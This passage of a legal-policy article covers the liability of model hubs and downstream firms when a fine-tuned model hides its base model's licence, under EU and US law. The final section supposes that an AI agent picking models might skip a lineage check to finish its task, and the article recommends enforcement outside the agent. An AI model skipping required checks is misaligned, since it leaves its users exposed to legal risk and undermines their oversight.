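Even a modifier who passes the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data. The Commission's template for training summaries has a field for such modifiers to name the earlier model, which is the closest the rules come to making base_model compulsory. Hardly anyone who fine-tunes a model on a hub will have to fill it in.

A hidden base also makes the threshold harder to apply. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that there are fallback values for modifiers who can't know or estimate how much computation the original took. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the value for ordinary general-purpose models as a third of 10²³ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so with 8 billion parameters the limit is

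(10²³ / 3) / (6 × 8 × 10⁹) ≈ 7 × 10¹¹ tokens.

That is 700 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion, which is still far more than the firm would use.

The firm could face more trouble if the hidden base model's licence excludes the EU, as some do, including those for Tencent's Hunyuan models. If a developer has explicitly excluded EU use and another company builds the model into a system sold there, that company becomes the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The firm could then owe the authorities documentation about training it knows nothing about.

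The Act's amendments haven't changed this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review). But it doesn't delay the duties for providers of general-purpose models (Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). The Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since 2 August 2026, though providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines aren't binding, so the Court of Justice could still interpret the Act differently.

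Gorwa and Veale considered whether a hub might be a "distributor" under the Act, and saw a conflict with the rules that protect websites from liability for their users' uploads. The Act's final text mostly avoids this conflict because it defines a distributor as someone who makes an AI system available, and weights without an application are normally a model, not a system. It also leaves the liability rules for hosts unchanged.

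### When does a hub have to act in the EU?

Under the Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal content that a user uploads if the host doesn't know about the content and acts quickly once it does. For damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. The Act bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store or to search actively for illegal activity. A law requiring hubs to test every upload's ancestry would therefore be hard to reconcile with the Act.

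Gorwa and Veale describe three ways to judge a model: by its intended use, by misuse the hub knows about, or by what the model could do. They compare these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. When a model's licence is hidden, the hub's liability depends on what it knows, but the firm's copyright liability is close to strict, so the firm can be liable even if neither of them knew about the licence.

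In our example, the hub's position changes when the base model's developer sends a notice. The hub gains the relevant knowledge from a notice only if a careful host could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. A claim such as "This looks like our model" probably isn't enough. A notice with a link to the repository, the base model's licence and a strong fingerprint match would be much harder to ignore, although the hub could still doubt whether copyright protects the weights.

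The Act's heaviest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gorwa and Veale judged that Hugging Face was probably well below this threshold in 2023. NVIDIA reported in 2026 that Hugging Face had 18 million users worldwide, which is also below the threshold, but the legal count can include visitors without accounts.

Smaller platforms still have to apply their own terms carefully and objectively, which Hugging Face may find difficult. In 2023 it removed a model that made China's leader Xi Jinping sing. Its staff relied on the licence of the underlying voice software, which bans political use, but 404 Media found similar models of Joe Biden still online. Hugging Face later said the rightsholder had requested the removal. Gorwa and Veale couldn't establish whether officials had pressured the company, and they found no published request for the removal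 of another model, named after Winnie the Pooh.

The Xi case shows what a hub could face if it found every model's parents and enforced their licences. Gorwa and Veale cite the licence of the Chinese model Baichuan 2, which forbids users to break Chinese law, and that of Falcon 180B, which forbids "exploiting" or "harming" living beings. A hub would have to interpret such terms for thousands of derived models. It would do better to show the parent and its licence, and normally leave enforcement to the rightsholder.

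### EU rules on security and injuries

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of digital products. Manufacturers must take due care that components made by others, including free software, don't make a product insecure, and they must list at least the product's main components in a bill of materials. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026.

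If the firm sells its chatbot as software that hotels install, the model would be one of the components it has to examine. A hidden base model matters here because the firm can't look up known flaws in a model it can't name. Hidden licence terms are irrelevant to this check, since they don't affect security. According to the Act's introduction, merely hosting products on an open repository doesn't count as supplying them to the market, so the Act is unlikely to make the hub responsible for the firm's checks.

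The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation without proving negligence if a defect injures them, damages their private property or destroys their personal data. It doesn't cover the developer's lost licence fees. But if a flaw in the hidden base leads the chatbot to give dangerous advice to a guest with an allergy, the guest could sue the firm, even though the flaw came from the model.

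The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This would protect a hobbyist who uploads a model, but not a company that builds that model into a product. A platform can be liable in limited circumstances, for instance if it lets consumers buy from traders and makes a product look like its own. An ordinary free download page doesn't fit that description well. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

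### US law

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. It might protect a model hub if a firm sued over an uploader's false description of a model. It doesn't protect the hub against a federal copyright claim from the base model's developer, because the law makes an exception for intellectual property.

For copyright, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) offers the hub protection similar to what the EU offers hosts. To qualify, the hub must not know of the infringement or ignore facts that make it obvious, must remove the material quickly after a valid notice, and must have a policy for repeat infringers. It doesn't have to monitor uploads.

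Hugging Face accepts takedown notices by email. If the uploader objects, the company tells the person who complained, who then has 14 business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026). Removing a model doesn't affect copies a firm has already put in its product.

Gorwa and Veale point out that uploaders who object to a takedown under the DMCA have to identify themselves, which may deter an honest anonymous uploader whose model merely resembles someone else's. In 2020, GitHub removed a popular tool for downloading YouTube videos, then restored it after public protest and legal advice. It then set up a $1 million defence fund for developers. A hub that removes models on fingerprint evidence could offer uploaders similar help.

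State laws on frontier AI barely apply to hubs. California's SB 53, for example, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, not hubs that only host them. A hub's owner could have duties under the law if it trains a large enough model itself, but those duties wouldn't extend to models that other people upload.

### Would checking make the hub more liable?

A hub's lawyers might advise it not to test where models come from, because without testing, the hub is less likely to know when a model's licence label is wrong.

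Both legal systems try to limit this incentive. Under the Digital Services Act, hosts don't lose their protection solely because they search for illegal content in good faith. In the US, a host's protection doesn't depend on monitoring, but in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012) a federal appeals court held that deliberate blindness to specific infringements can count as knowledge, so a policy of never looking carries some legal risk.

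The risk comes from finding a possible license conflict and ignoring it. Suppose the hub's software concludes that the firm's model descends from the non-commercial base, but the hub's database shows the Apache label. The hub now has specific evidence of a possible problem. If it ignores that evidence and the base model's developer later sues, the hub will be worse off than if it had never run the test. Hugging Face already has this problem, because its metadata contains the 11,001 mismatched pairs that Stalnaker and colleagues counted.

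The hub takes on legal risk when it publishes its own conclusions. The protections for hosts cover what users provide, but a label written by the hub is the hub's own statement. If the label reads "licence verified" and the parent model's licence forbids commercial use, a firm that used the model commercially can argue that it relied on the label. If the hub wrongly calls an uploader's claim false, the uploader may have a case for damage to their reputation. Hugging Face's disclaimers might defeat the firm's claim, but their exception for gross negligence could apply if the hub knew its test often failed.

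Careful wording reduces both risks. "Weights closely match this model, whose licence forbids commercial use" is accurate even if a court later decides that the licence doesn't bind the firm. The hub should then ask the uploader for an explanation and record what it did.

Testing probably raises the liability of a hub that ignores the results. The effect is less clear for a hub that acts on them, because it takes on some risk from its own labels but will host fewer infringing models and can answer complaints with evidence. No court seems to have ruled on a lineage label yet. Lawmakers could make the decision to test easier by protecting hubs that publish results in good faith and correct their errors promptly, which would be a smaller step than requiring the tests.

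### What should the firm have done?

Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assigns much of the checking to companies that use models. Its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) advises organisations to have policies for the risks of AI components made by others, including the risk of infringing intellectual property. A 2024 NIST guide to secure software development for generative AI recommends verifying a model's origin and integrity before using it.

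CoSAI wants users to verify signatures themselves and to reject any model that doesn't meet a written policy. The policy can include rules unrelated to signatures, such as a ban on pickle files. Users who change a model and publish it become producers and should pass on the origin information they checked.

This is good advice for a bank but ambitious for a firm with ten employees. It also wouldn't have caught the hidden licence without a lineage test, since a false label can carry a valid signature. Chang and colleagues suggest that buyers require a bill of materials and combine it with technical checks proportionate to the risk. That works when buyers can negotiate with a seller, but people who download a stranger's model from Hugging Face don't negotiate terms.

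For a commercial product, the firm could reasonably have done four things:

- run a lineage test on the exact version it planned to use;
- read the licence of every parent it found, not just the one on the model's page;
- keep the results, the date and the file hashes;
- choose another model if the test found no parent and the uploader couldn't explain how they had trained it.

The third step wouldn't excuse infringement, but it would help to show that the firm had acted in good faith.

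A signature can help a developer show that someone else altered a model later. But if the developer released a faulty model, the signature is evidence that the faulty files came from them. CoSAI is therefore too optimistic when it claims that signing leaves developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures".

### When an AI agent chooses the model

The firm's engineer might tell an AI agent to find, install and test a good small model for hotel enquiries. The agent could compare dozens of candidates in an afternoon, and the engineer might never open a model card.

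The agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be liable. Hugging Face's terms make users responsible for "any action taken with your Account", and users must also cover claims that arise when another party uses their credentials. So if the agent downloads the model with the hidden licence, the firm is in much the same position as if the engineer had chosen it. The firm might have a claim against the agent's maker, depending on their contract and what the maker had promised.

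The agent may also click to accept a model owner's licence terms. Under the US E-SIGN Act, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A firm that gave an agent its login and told it to get a model would find it hard to argue that the click wasn't attributable to it, so it could be bound by a licence that no employee has read.

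An agent can check origins more easily than a person can. It can run modelDNA on every candidate, compare the licences and record the result. But an agent that reads only the metadata will accept the Apache label as readily as a hurried engineer would, and may repeat the mistake in every project.

The firm should therefore enforce the rule outside the agent. If the company's download server refuses models that have no recorded lineage result, the agent can't skip the check to finish its task. The server can also hold back any model whose licence needs acceptance until an employee has read the licence. The hub can help by publishing its lineage results, including "not tested", in a form that software can read.
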